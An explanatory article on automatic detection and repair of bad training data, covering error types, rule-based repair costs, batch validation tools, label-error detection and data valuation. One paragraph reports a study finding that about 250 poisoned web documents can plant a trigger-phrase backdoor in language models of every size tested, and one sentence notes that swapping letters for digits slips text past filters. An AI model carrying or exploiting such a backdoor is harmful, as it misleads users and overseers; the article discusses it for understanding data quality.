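# Automatic detection and repair of bad training data

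## What counts as bad training data, and what does it mean to repair it?

A machine-learning model learns from training data, which consists of examples such as table rows, labelled photographs or pages of text. Training data usually includes some bad examples, whose content is wrong, missing, contradictory, mislabelled or deliberately planted. For instance, someone leaves a form field empty, two databases disagree about the same customer, or an annotator labels a cat as a dog. Detection means deciding that some part of the data is probably wrong. Repair means changing the data to remove the error, whether by deleting a row or by replacing a value or label.

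Much of the theory comes from two fields that faced the same problem before machine learning did. Database researchers study tables that break explicit rules, and national statistics offices have looked for ways to correct survey forms by computer since around the 1970s.

### Kinds of error

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between what a database holds about something and what is true of it. It covers 35 types of error and warning sign in tables, and most of its examples come from one invented company's staff records.

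The simplest kind of bad data is a missing value. For example, an employee may have no hire date on file, although every employee started on some day. A missing value can also be disguised. If a new employee has not supplied a tax number and the database doesn't allow an empty field, somebody may type 12 345 678 901, which fills the field and has the right format.

Wrong values also vary in how easy they are to detect. A salary of −65,000 is impossible, so a simple range check catches it. A salary of 10,000 where the true figure is 54,000 is plausible, so the error can't be detected from that value alone.

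A contradiction involves at least two values. In the invented company, each department should have one manager, but one row lists manager 103 for department 20 and another lists manager 105. Two values in the same row can also conflict. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) gives the example of a ZIP code that does not belong to the city beside it.

Duplicates are several records of one real thing, often with small differences. For example, the company's list of certificates includes the same certificate under both C_HANATEC_18 and C-HANATEC-18. In machine learning, duplicates cause trouble when a record appears in both the training data and the test data, because a model can then pass that part of the test from memory. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical phrase, "Hunger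 – don't want to eat", that appears in both.

A wrong label is an error in the answer the model should learn to give, such as the label "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Wrong labels can be very common. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of CIFAR-10N, a collection of human labels for small photographs, in which 9.0%, 17.2% and 40.2% of the labels were wrong.

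Unlike all of these, planted examples are added deliberately. An attacker might publish web pages that teach a language model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, which security researchers call a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

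Bhadauria and colleagues distinguish errors from error indicators, which are patterns that suggest an error but need human judgement. In their example, one employee's salary of 205,000 is an outlier because most colleagues earn between 40,000 and 80,000, but it is correct. Broken rules are also indicators, since the rule may be out of date. Data can also be correct in every cell but poorly suited to its purpose, which is why Dong, Sahri and Palpanas, in *Data Quality Awareness*, measure quality by "fitness for use". A breast cancer dataset with very few men in it may need some adjustment before training, but if few men had the disease, there is nothing to repair.

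### Noticing, locating, correcting

*The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) uses the accounting rule that profit equals turnover minus total costs to distinguish detection, error localization and correction. Suppose a firm reports a turnover of 100, total costs of 70 and a profit of 40. A computer can detect the error with one subtraction, but that doesn't show which figure is wrong. The profit might really be 30, the turnover 110 or the costs 60. Error localization means deciding which figure to change, and correction means finding a value to replace it.

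More rules help locate the error. If the firm also reports employee costs of 50 and other costs of 20, these add up to the stated total of 70, so changing the total would break a rule that currently holds. Statistics offices usually follow a principle that Ivan Fellegi and Tim Holt published in 1976, which is to make the record satisfy all the rules by changing as few fields as possible. Here that means leaving the costs alone and changing either profit or turnover, but the principle doesn't determine which. Later versions weight each field by its reliability and minimise the total weight of the changed fields, which settles the choice if there is reason to trust one field more.

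The jobs also interact. Massoli (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*, describes a household survey that asks whether the household received a housing allowance, how much it received, and what it spent on housing in total. In this example, the allowance cannot exceed the expenditure. One household answers yes and reports an allowance above its expenditure of 1,000 euros. An editor can lower the allowance to 1,000 euros or less. The editor can instead change the yes to a no, but must then delete the amount, because a household without an allowance must leave that question blank. Both corrected records pass every check, but Massoli notes that this does not guarantee that the new values are accurate.

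In machine-learning work, "detection" usually means both noticing that something is wrong and locating the error. *Automatic Data Repair* (Ni, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes data cleaning as two stages, and its detection stage may output either the wrong values or only the sets of values that together break a rule. In the second case, whoever repairs the data must still work out which values in each set are wrong. This difficulty mostly disappears with labels. If a photograph is fine and its label is wrong, only the label has to change, and the repair consists of choosing among the other classes.

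Firms often report amounts in euros on a form that asks for thousands of euros. De Waal and colleagues note that an error with a known cause like this is easy to fix reliably once someone has spotted it, in this case by dividing the amount by a thousand. Errors are harder to correct when nobody knows what caused them.

### Possible responses

People who run a training pipeline can handle a suspect record without repairing it. *Manage data quality with pipeline expectations* describes how users of the data platform Databricks can attach a condition to a table, such as an age between 0 and 120, and choose what happens to records that fail it. By default, the platform keeps the record and counts the failure, but users can have it drop the record or stop the update until a person intervenes. They can also build a quarantine, which sets invalid records aside without losing them or stopping the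 processing of the rest.

Blocking a batch, setting a record aside and deleting a row can all be done without knowing the right value. The first two keep the error away from the model but leave it uncorrected. Deletion counts as a repair, but a crude one, because it discards the good cells in the row along with the bad one. It is still the most common fix for mislabelled examples, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

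The remaining responses put new values into the data. Filling in, which statisticians call imputation, supplies a value for an empty cell, either predicted from the other fields by a statistical model or copied from a similar, complete record (a "donor"). Statistics offices often replace a wrong value the same way, by blanking the field they distrust and then filling it in. Relabelling gives an example a different class. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes for its scoring that every flagged label later receives its true class, but notes that relabelling in practice can leave errors in place or add new ones.

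Text can be repaired more loosely, by rewriting it. *Recycling the Web* (2025) has a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reason about the purpose of a web document and then write an improved version. It rewrites every document in the starting pool, then filters the results with a second, much smaller model. No step locates an error, and often the documents contain no error of the kind found in the staff records, only writing too incoherent or thin for a model to learn much from.

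### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score detection and repair with the same few numbers. Take a table of 1,000 rows, 50 of them wrong, and a detector that flags 40 rows, 30 of them rightly. Its precision is the share of flags that are right, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Its recall is the share of errors that it caught, 30 out of 50, or 0.6. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into their harmonic mean:

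$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For this detector, F1 is about 0.67. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is lower than the ordinary average when precision and recall differ. A detector with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.55.

A detector can estimate the number of errors in a dataset correctly even when many of the examples it flags are not errors. Li and colleagues point out that the share of examples a detector flags equals the true share of errors multiplied by recall divided by precision (R/P). A detector with precision and recall both at 0.6 therefore reports the right number of errors, although four in ten of its flags are false.

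For repair, *Guided Data Repair* (2011) defines precision as the number of correctly updated values divided by the number of all updated values, and recall as the number of correctly updated values divided by the number of values that were incorrect at the start. A bad repair can score well on both. Ni and colleagues imagine a table with 10 wrong cells and an algorithm that processes 100 cells, 80 of which end up right, including all 10 that began wrong. Precision is 0.8 and recall is 1.0. But 70 of those 80 cells were already right, and the algorithm has made 20 other correct cells wrong, so the table now has twice as many errors as before. They propose the error drop rate, which is the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced, divided by the number at the start. In this example it is (10 − 20)/10, or −1.

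All of these scores require the true values. A repair program running on real data doesn't have them, so it has to choose repairs by some other criterion.

### An office in two cities

Automatic repair usually relies on a set of rules and a notion of cost. The most studied kind of rule is the functional dependency, which requires rows that agree on some columns to agree on another. For example, rows with the same city must have the same state. In symbols, a table satisfies the dependency X → Y if, for any two rows t and s, t[X] = s[X] implies t[Y] = s[Y]. Only a pair of rows can violate such a rule, and the rule doesn't determine which of the two is wrong.

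Livshits, Kimelfeld and Roy (2017), in *Computing Optimal Repairs for Functional Dependencies*, illustrate the problem with a table of offices.

| Row | City | Facility | Floor | Room | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | HQ | 3 | 322 | 2 |
| 2 | Madrid | HQ | 30 | 322 | 1 |
| 3 | Madrid | HQ | 1 | 122 | 1 |
| 4 | London | Lab1 | 3 | B35 | 2 |

The two rules are that a facility is in one city (facility → city) and that a room in a facility is on one floor (facility, room → floor). Each row's weight is the penalty for changing that row, and can represent how much someone trusts it.

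Rows 1 and 2 conflict because they list different cities for headquarters and different floors for the same room. Row 1 also conflicts with row 3 on the city. Row 4 has no conflicts.

A subset repair deletes rows until no violation is left, and its cost is the total weight of the deleted rows. An update repair keeps every row and changes cells, and each changed cell costs the weight of its row:

$$\text{cost of deletions} = \sum_{i\ \text{deleted}} w_i \qquad\qquad \text{cost of updates} = \sum_i w_i\, h_i$$

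where w is the weight of row i and h is the number of cells changed in it. The smallest repair of either type is the one with the lowest cost. Livshits and colleagues work through three deletions and three updates:

| Repair | Cost | Where HQ ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Delete row 1 | 2 | Madrid |
| Delete rows 2 and 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Paris |
| Delete rows 1 and 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Madrid |
| Rename the facility in row 1 to "F01" | 2 × 1 = 2 | Madrid |
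| Set row 2 to floor 3 and Paris, and row 3 to Paris | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 | Paris |
| Set row 1 to floor 30 and Madrid | 2 × 2 = 4 | Madrid |

Deleting row 1 and deleting rows 2 and 3 tie for the lowest possible cost, but they leave headquarters in different cities. The updates don't settle the choice either. One of the three listed has the lowest cost, 2, but it invents a facility, F01, that appears nowhere in the original table, so that row 1 can stay in Paris without contradicting the other rows. Another update, not listed, gives row 2 an invented facility name and sets the city in row 3 to Paris. It also costs 2, and it puts headquarters back in Paris.

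Livshits and colleagues suggest using the lowest total weight of deleted rows to estimate how dirty a table is, and so how much work a person will need to clean it. Finding this minimum is easy with four rows, but for many sets of rules it becomes very hard as tables grow. Whether the minimum repair puts headquarters in Paris or Madrid depends entirely on the weights. The two cities are tied under the current weights, so a program has to choose between them arbitrarily. Raising the weight of row 1 to 3 would make the answer Paris, while lowering it to 1 would make it Madrid. A person might suspect that floor 30 is a slip for floor 3 and trust row 1 for that reason, or might simply know where the company has its headquarters. Neither the two rules nor the weights contain that knowledge, so even the minimum repair may be false.

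## How do automatic systems detect bad training data?

Data scientists catch a lot of bad data by eye while developing a model, for instance by plotting a column and noticing a spike at zero. Once the model is in production, it may retrain every few hours or days on data that nobody has looked at. In *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about the move from development to production and found that much of the work is building automatic substitutes for the person who used to watch the data, including data quality checks.

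Some automatic systems test whether a whole batch of new data, such as one day's records, is fit for training. Others look for individual cells, labels or examples that are wrong.

### Comparing a batch with expectations

Google checks batches of data with a system called TensorFlow Data Validation. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues report in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that hundreds of product teams at Google used it to check several petabytes of data a day. The system first computes statistics for each feature, which is roughly a column: how many examples have the feature, how many values each example has for it, and how often each value occurs. It uses these statistics to infer a schema, which is a list of expectations that engineers can edit. For example, the schema might state that the feature "event" is a string, that every example has exactly one, and that it comes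 from a short list of permitted values.

The system computes the same statistics for every later batch and raises an alert if they don't match the schema. If "event" contains an unfamiliar value, for example, the alert shows the feature and the value, and an engineer has to decide whether the data is wrong or the schema is out of date.

The system also compares training data with serving data, which is the data the deployed model uses to make predictions. Separate programs often produce the two, and a bug in either program can create a difference between them, called training-serving skew. For a feature with a fixed set of values, one simple measure of skew is the largest difference in the share of any single value:

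$$d(p,q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Here p and q are the shares of each value in the two datasets. If phones make up 60% of the devices in the training data and 52% in the serving data, and no other device type's share differs by more, the distance is 0.08. The system raises an alert if the distance exceeds a limit set by an engineer. A standard significance test would be less useful, because with millions of examples it detects differences too small to matter.

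One team at Google received an alert about a text feature whose values in the serving data never occurred in the training data. The serving program wrote the values in lower case and the training program wrote them in camel case ("likeThis"), so the model treated them as different words. The team added a step that converted the training values to lower case, and the model improved measurably.

Engineers using Amazon's Deequ write constraints that their data should satisfy. Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, compare these to unit tests for code. In their example, a video service checks its viewing logs before using them to train a recommender. Its engineers specify that the customer ID must never be missing, each viewing must start before it ends, and the priority must always be "hi" or "lo". Deequ works out which statistics these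 constraints require, computes them in as few passes over the data as it can, and reports which constraints failed and by how much. In this case, only 83.3% of the rows have a permitted priority.

A constraint can also compare a new batch with earlier ones. The video service gets a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four. *Deequ* also gives the example of requiring movie trailers to last between 30 and 300 seconds. This range catches a program that accidentally switches to milliseconds or fills in missing durations with 0.

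Since tables can have hundreds of columns, Deequ can also suggest constraints from a sample. If a column has no missing values in the sample, Deequ suggests that it should never have any. If some values are missing, Deequ estimates a confidence interval for the share of values present and suggests its lower end as the minimum. If a column has only a few distinct values, Deequ suggests that all future values should come from the same set. Schelter and colleagues want a person to approve the suggestions, because a rule that fits the sample may not hold for later data. For example, if a legitimate value is missing from the sample, Deequ will flag it the first time it appears.

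### Why false alarms accumulate

A batch normally fails if any one of its constraints fails, so every added constraint brings another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a table has 67 constraints, and each of them wrongly fails on 1% of good batches, independently of the others. The share of good batches that set off at least one alarm is then

$$1 - 0.99^{67} \approx 0.49$$

Large companies have far more features than this. A statistical test at the usual 5% level, applied to 20,000 features, flags about 1,000 of them on a day when nothing is wrong. Some of the changes these tests detect are real but harmless, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Features also tend to change together. A video service may record whether each user watched for at least one second, two seconds and five seconds, so a single cause can set off alarms for all three features.

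Engineers start to ignore alarms that are usually false. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier tool at Meta that engineers abandoned after having to tune its alert thresholds by hand. The paper presents a replacement, GATE, meant to raise fewer false alarms without manual tuning.

GATE summarises each day's data separately, using six statistics per feature: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share of the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's. It then converts each statistic Q into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of the same statistic over the previous seven days:

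$$z = \frac{Q_{\text{today}} - \text{mean}(Q_{\text{last 7 days}})}{\text{sd}(Q_{\text{last 7 days}})}$$

Next, GATE clusters features whose statistics are correlated and averages the absolute values of their z-scores within each cluster. A hundred related audio features therefore count as one group instead of triggering a hundred alerts. This reduces the day's data to a single row of numbers, six per cluster. GATE measures how far this row is from those of the most similar earlier days on which nothing went wrong, and raises an alert if the distance is unusually large. Because it compares the day with individual past days instead of their average, it can match a Saturday with an earlier Saturday.

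Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two datasets from Meta's recommender systems, each covering about a month and tens of thousands of features. They counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose, its predictions became poorly calibrated, or clicks fell, in each case by more than a set amount. They set the alert threshold to catch 90% of the bad days and measured precision. Their best method was 2.9 times as precise on one dataset and 1.3 times as precise on the other as an earlier method that treats all features alike.

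This result comes from only about 60 days of data. On the second dataset, where around half the days were bad, GATE's average precision across all thresholds was about a tenth lower than the older method's. GATE also needs at least a week of history before its alerts are meaningful. But its clusters helped engineers find causes. In one case, a model had performed badly for several days, and most of its more than 10,000 features had at least one odd statistic. The names of the features in the most unusual cluster pointed to a sound-related bug.

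### Deriving checks from the code

An accurate check of the data doesn't always show whether the data will cause trouble. In *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues point out that some models ignore many of their input features, so a change in an ignored feature raises an alarm but has no effect. Conversely, replacing letters with digits can get adult language past a filter, and a general check on the data won't detect it.

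*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates both problems with an invented travel company that uses Deequ's suggested constraints to check its bookings. One night a batch passes, but the program that emails discounts to customers crashes because a completed booking has no email address. The next night the constraints reject a batch over an unfamiliar location, "GER", and a rare guest category, although every program can handle both. The engineers let the batch through, but the model's training job then crashes because the revenue values are all the same and the code divides by their standard deviation, which is zero.

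PrismaDV tries to prevent such failures by reading the program that will use the data. A language model identifies the columns the program uses and the lines of code that process them. It then describes in plain English what the code assumes about each column, and turns these assumptions into constraints that Deequ can run. For the discount program, one constraint would require every completed booking to have an email address. PrismaDV discards any constraint that doesn't run or that fails on a sample of data known to work.

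To test it, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with five datasets and 60 programs. A language model wrote most of the code, and the researchers checked all of it by hand. They damaged each dataset in 25 ways, which gave 1,500 pairs of a program and a damaged batch. Each program contained assertions that stated its assumptions, and a batch counted as bad for a program if the program crashed or an assertion failed. By this standard, 673 pairs were bad and 827 were safe. The researchers removed the assertions before giving the programs to the systems.

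| System | False alarms (of 827 safe) | Missed (of 673 bad) | Published F1 | F1 for finding bad batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ, suggested constraints | 693 | 113 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 217 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5, prompted with examples | 636 | 59 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| SWE-agent (a coding agent) with GPT-5 | 648 | 51 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
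| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

PrismaDV raises far fewer false alarms than the other systems. Deequ, which suggested an average of 67 constraints per test, rejected 84% of the safe batches. PrismaDV with GPT-5 rejected 14% of them, but it missed 45% of the bad batches.

The published F1 scores treat safe batches as the class to be found, which overstates PrismaDV's lead for someone who wants to find bad data. The last column recalculates F1 from the same counts with bad batches as the target. By that measure, PrismaDV with GPT-5 does no better than the coding agent and only slightly better than a test that rejects every batch, which would score 0.62. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PrismaDV still has a clear lead. Which version of F1 is preferable depends on whether a false alarm or a missed error is worse.

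In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues gave every system 63 pieces of code, each with one good and one bad dataset. PrismaDV with GPT-5 classified 109 of the 126 datasets correctly, compared with 90 for GPT-5 prompted with examples and 71 for Deequ.

It is less clear which part of PrismaDV accounts for its advantage. When the researchers removed the step that infers assumptions, F1 on the larger benchmark fell by only 0.17 percentage points. They did not report results without the filter that discards constraints that fail on the sample. That filter may explain a good part of the advantage, since the prompted models often produced a correct constraint along with others that did not hold on the data.

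Chen and colleagues also used failed constraints to improve the prompts for PrismaDV's language model, since constraints that pass reveal little. If a constraint fails but the program runs correctly, the constraint raised a false alarm. If both fail, the constraint may have caught the problem, or another column may have made the program fail. In a separate test with a smaller model, the improved prompts raised the published kind of F1 from 0.68 to 0.73 on new batches for familiar programs, but only from 0.66 to 0.68 when both the batches and the programs were new.

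### Finding wrong cells

A failed batch check may identify a column, but the column can have millions of cells. Many programs can flag individual cells, such as when a number is far from the others, a date has an odd format, or two rows break a functional dependency. Each program catches only some kinds of error, and most need someone to choose their settings.

Raha, which Mohammad Mahdavi, Ziawasch Abedjan and colleagues published in 2019, runs many such detectors with many different settings and learns how to combine them. For each cell, it records which detectors flagged it. For example, if a range check and an outlier check flag a salary of −65,000 but a format check does not, the cell gets the code (1, 1, 0). Within each column, Raha then groups cells with similar codes. It picks a small number of rows for a person to check, to cover as many groups as possible. When the person marks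 a cell as wrong or right, Raha provisionally gives the rest of the group the same label, and it uses these labels to train a classifier for the column.

This saves a lot of labelling, but Raha can't separate cells that get the same results from all its detectors. If a salary of 10,000 is wrong but plausible, and no detector flags it, it gets the code (0, 0, 0), the same code as the correct salaries around it. More labels won't help unless some detector gives different results for the wrong salary and the correct ones.

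A newer system, Auto-Test (2025), doesn't need labels for each table. It learns what kinds of values belong together from a large collection of other tables, and flags values that don't fit. Chen and colleagues wanted to compare it with PrismaDV but could not get its code to run after several hours. Detectors like these can also be used to limit a repair program to the cells they flag.

### Finding wrong labels

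A classifier can help find mistakes in its training labels. If a photograph is labelled "cat" but a model gives "fox" a high probability, the label may be wrong. The model should not have trained on that photograph, since it might have memorised the label. The usual solution is to split the data into several parts and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others.

It remains to decide how high the probability must be. A single cutoff works poorly, because a model may be confident about dogs in general but hesitant about foxes. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, gives each class its own threshold. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the model assigns to j over the examples that carry the label j:

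$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|} \sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Here X_j is the set of examples labelled j. An example counts as probably belonging to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it meets more than one threshold, it counts towards the most probable of those classes.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.70 for cats, 0.80 for dogs and 0.55 for foxes. A photograph labelled "cat" has a probability of 0.60 for fox and 0.25 for cat. It passes only the fox threshold, so its label is likely an error. Another photograph labelled "cat" has a probability of 0.75 for dog. That is below the dog threshold, so the method doesn't count the photograph, even though dog is the model's best guess.

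Counting every photograph this way produces a matrix. In this invented dataset, 100 photographs have the label "cat", 100 "dog" and 50 "fox":

| Given label | Probably cat | Probably dog | Probably fox | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 68 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Dog | 4 | 76 | 0 | 20 |
| Fox | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

The 16 photographs outside the diagonal are the likely errors. To estimate the total number of errors, the method scales each row up to the full number of photographs with that label. Here each row grows by a quarter, giving an estimated 20 errors among 250 photographs, or 8%. The matrix also shows that annotators mistook foxes for cats, but not the reverse.

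In 2021, Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied confident learning to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks and had crowd workers check the labels it flagged. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The workers confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors, so deleting everything the method flagged would have removed a lot of good data.

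Error rates also depend on how people collect the labels. This is why the three versions of CIFAR-10N differ so much, although all use the same three human labels for each photograph. The cleanest version takes the majority label, the middle one picks a label at random, and the worst uses a wrong label whenever any of the three people gave one.

Karlaš, Salimi and Schelter note in *Navigating Data Errors in Machine Learning Pipelines* that confident learning needs a sufficiently good model. It also has trouble with consistent mistakes. If annotators label nearly every fox as a cat, the model learns to do the same, and the method misses the errors. A related method, the area under the margin, uses the model's scores during training. On each pass through the data, it takes the score for an example's given label and subtracts the highest score for any other class. It then averages these differences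 across passes. Correct labels tend to have high averages because similar examples support them. For a wrong label, similar examples push the model towards another class, so the average is low or negative.

### Measuring an example's effect on the model

Karlaš and colleagues use a broader definition of a data error: any problem in the training data that causes problems in the model's behaviour. One can then look for errors by measuring how much each example helps or harms the model, whether its fault lies in the label, a feature or something else. Let v(S) be the quality of a model trained on the set of examples S, for instance its accuracy on separate validation data. The simplest score for example i is the drop in quality when it is left out of the full training set N:

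$$\text{leave-one-out}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

One method scores a training example by training the model with and without it and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. If accuracy is 0.87 with the example and 0.82 without it, the score is 0.05. A negative score means the model does better without the example, which makes the example suspicious. But scoring every example in a dataset of a million would take a million extra training runs.

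Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. They use calculus to work out how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change the loss on the validation data:

$$\text{influence}_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i (the direction of parameter change that increases that loss fastest), and g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation data. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive result means removing the example would increase the validation loss, so the example is useful, while a negative result means the example is probably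 harmful.

Even this formula requires too much computation to evaluate directly for a large model. A model with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so practical versions approximate the product without writing out the matrix. The formula is itself an approximation. It assumes that removing one example changes the parameters only slightly and that training has settled at a minimum.

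Both scores can be misleading when the dataset contains duplicates. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.5 with no training data and 0.9 after training on a certain example, and the dataset consists of two copies of this example. Removing either copy leaves the other, so the accuracy stays at 0.9 and each copy has a leave-one-out score of zero. A harmful example that has a duplicate can go undetected for the same reason.

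The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, solves this by averaging an example's contribution over all the subsets S to which one could add it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the examples in S come before i when all n examples are put in random order. Each of the two copies has a one-half chance of coming first and adding 0.4, and adds nothing if it comes second. Each therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.2, and the two values add up to the total gain of 0.4.

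Computing exact Shapley values is impractical for most models, because n examples have 2^n subsets. Just 30 examples would require more than a billion training runs. Karlaš and colleagues review several ways to reduce this computation. One is to use a random sample of orderings of the training examples, although each ordering still involves retraining the model many times. Another is to replace the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the same label as the most similar training example. Adding a training example then changes a prediction only if it becomes the most similar one, so a program can compute exact Shapley values after sorting the data once. However, these values may be misleading for a large neural network, which can respond to the data quite differently.

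A 2025 method by Jiachen Wang and colleagues needs only a single training run. Neural networks learn in many small steps, each of which uses a few examples. To a first approximation, a step with learning rate η (the size of the step) reduces the validation loss by η times the sum of g_val · g_i over the examples it uses. Since this is a plain sum, each example's share doesn't depend on which others are present, and its Shapley value for the step is simply its own term. Adding these up over all steps t gives

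$$\phi_i \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, g_{\text{val},t} \cdot g_{i,t}$$

with terms only for the steps that used example i. This makes scores feasible for models that are too expensive to retrain, but the result describes one particular training run and ignores most interactions between examples.

These scores are an imperfect guide to errors. A correct example from a rare group can score low because it reduces accuracy on validation data that contains few such cases. A wrong value in a column that the model ignores will score close to zero. Mistakes in the validation data may also make correct training examples look harmful. When a program combines several source tables to produce a training example, the example's score does not identify which table contained the mistake. Still, the scores give reviewers a sensible order for checking examples, and some researchers repair only the most influential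 ones.

### After the alert

None of the batch systems described here changes the data when it finds a problem. TensorFlow Data Validation can propose a schema edit to permit an unfamiliar value, but it doesn't propose a replacement value in the data. For the camel-case feature, the team diagnosed and fixed the bug themselves.

With Deequ, a failed test can stop the pipeline, set the data aside and notify an engineer. PrismaDV follows the same procedure. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes how a failing batch is quarantined until engineers fix the data by hand.

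At Meta, Shankar and colleagues decided not to clean every corrupted row, since their models already performed well. Instead, they wanted to stop a model trained on bad data from replacing the one in use. But the model in use gets more out of date with every update it misses, so a system can't simply block them all.

Methods that examine single examples usually either list suspect examples for someone to review or remove them before training. Confident learning tabulates given labels against estimated true labels, so it also identifies a likely replacement for each label it flags. But people normally use it to delete flagged examples rather than relabel them.

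One check in Deequ comes close to repair. An engineer can require that a customer's country be predictable from their postcode and city with 99% precision. Deequ trains a model on some of the rows, predicts the country in the others, and compares its predictions with the recorded values. Where they differ, the prediction is a candidate for the correct value, but Deequ reports only the overall score and does not change the cells.

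## Why is knowing that a value is wrong not enough to correct it?

Deequ can predict a customer's country because the postcode and city almost determine it. For many wrong values, the surrounding data doesn't indicate the right one, so a program can identify the wrong cell but has no way to fix it. Even when a fix is possible, automatic repair can damage correct cells or enforce a mistaken rule.

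### How much information is left

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, divide errors into three classes according to what the repairer can still see.

A locally reversible error leaves the correct value in the row but in the wrong form. In a table of craft beers, for example, some rows have the state attached to the end of the city's name and an empty state field. A program given the intended format can separate the city from the state.

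An error can narrow the correct value to a few candidates without showing which one is right. In a table of films that combines records from the websites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, 190 rows have a range such as "2014 2015 2016" where the release year should be. The middle year is correct in 167 of these rows, or 88%. A program that always picks the middle year will get the other 23 wrong, and the range doesn't show which rows those are.

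An underdetermined error leaves too little information to work out the correct value. The same 190 rows also have the wrong film identifier. For the film *American Ultra*, the table should contain IMDb's code, tt3316948, but it contains "american_ultra", which comes from the film's address on Rotten Tomatoes. The code can't be worked out from the title, so a repairer needs a source that links the two.

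No algorithm can get around this. Imagine two correct tables that differ only in one film's code, and suppose the same error replaces the code with the title in both. The damaged tables are now identical, so an algorithm will treat them identically, and any code it writes will be wrong for at least one of them. It can guess, but its chance of guessing right has a ceiling:

$$P(\text{correct repair}) \le \max_v P(v \mid D)$$

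Here D is everything the repairer can see, and v ranges over the possible true values. If the year range is the only clue, the ceiling is about 0.88. If all seven-digit codes are equally likely, the ceiling is one in ten million. A better algorithm can get closer to the ceiling, but raising it requires more information.

Yang and colleagues saw this when they gave the film table to a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which restored 78 of the 190 codes. When they replaced the films with invented ones that had random codes, the model restored none. For the real films, the model was the outside source because it had learned some of the codes during training.

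The missing information may also be elsewhere in the same table. Yang and colleagues tested a repair program called Baran on a table in which each hospital appears many times, and gave it the exact locations of the wrong cells. When Baran was given only 20 rows at a time, all from different hospitals, its F1 for repairing names, addresses and other identifying details was about 0.3. With the whole table, its F1 was above 0.9, because it could use other rows about the same hospital. Whether the correct value can be determined therefore depends on how much data the repairer has.

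It can be hard to tell which class an error belongs to. The film table gives 105 running times in hours and minutes instead of minutes. Although these seem to need only conversion, the converted figure matches the reference value in only 50 cases, because the two websites often disagree about how long a film is.

Database researchers often assume that the repairer has master data, a trusted reference table. *Automatic Weighted Matching Rectifying Rule Discovery for Data Repairing* (2019) describes "editing rules", which experts write using master data, and "fixing rules", which need neither master data nor users but can repair only a few errors. Ni and colleagues point out that authoritative sources are often unavailable. This is one reason programs score worse at repair than at detection.

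### When repair adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a table has 1,000,000 cells, of which 10,000 are wrong. A detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct cells. Correct cells outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so the detector flags 9,900 correct cells along with 9,000 errors, and its precision is only 0.48.

Now suppose a repair program replaces the value in every flagged cell. It fixes 70% of the flagged errors, and since it never writes back the existing value, it spoils every correct cell it touches. The table then contains:

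| Source of error | Wrong cells |
|---|---|
| Errors the detector missed | 1,000 |
| Flagged errors that received another wrong value | 2,700 |
| Correct cells that the program overwrote | 9,900 |
| Total | 13,600 |

The program has fixed 6,300 errors and added 9,900, which gives an error drop rate of −0.36.

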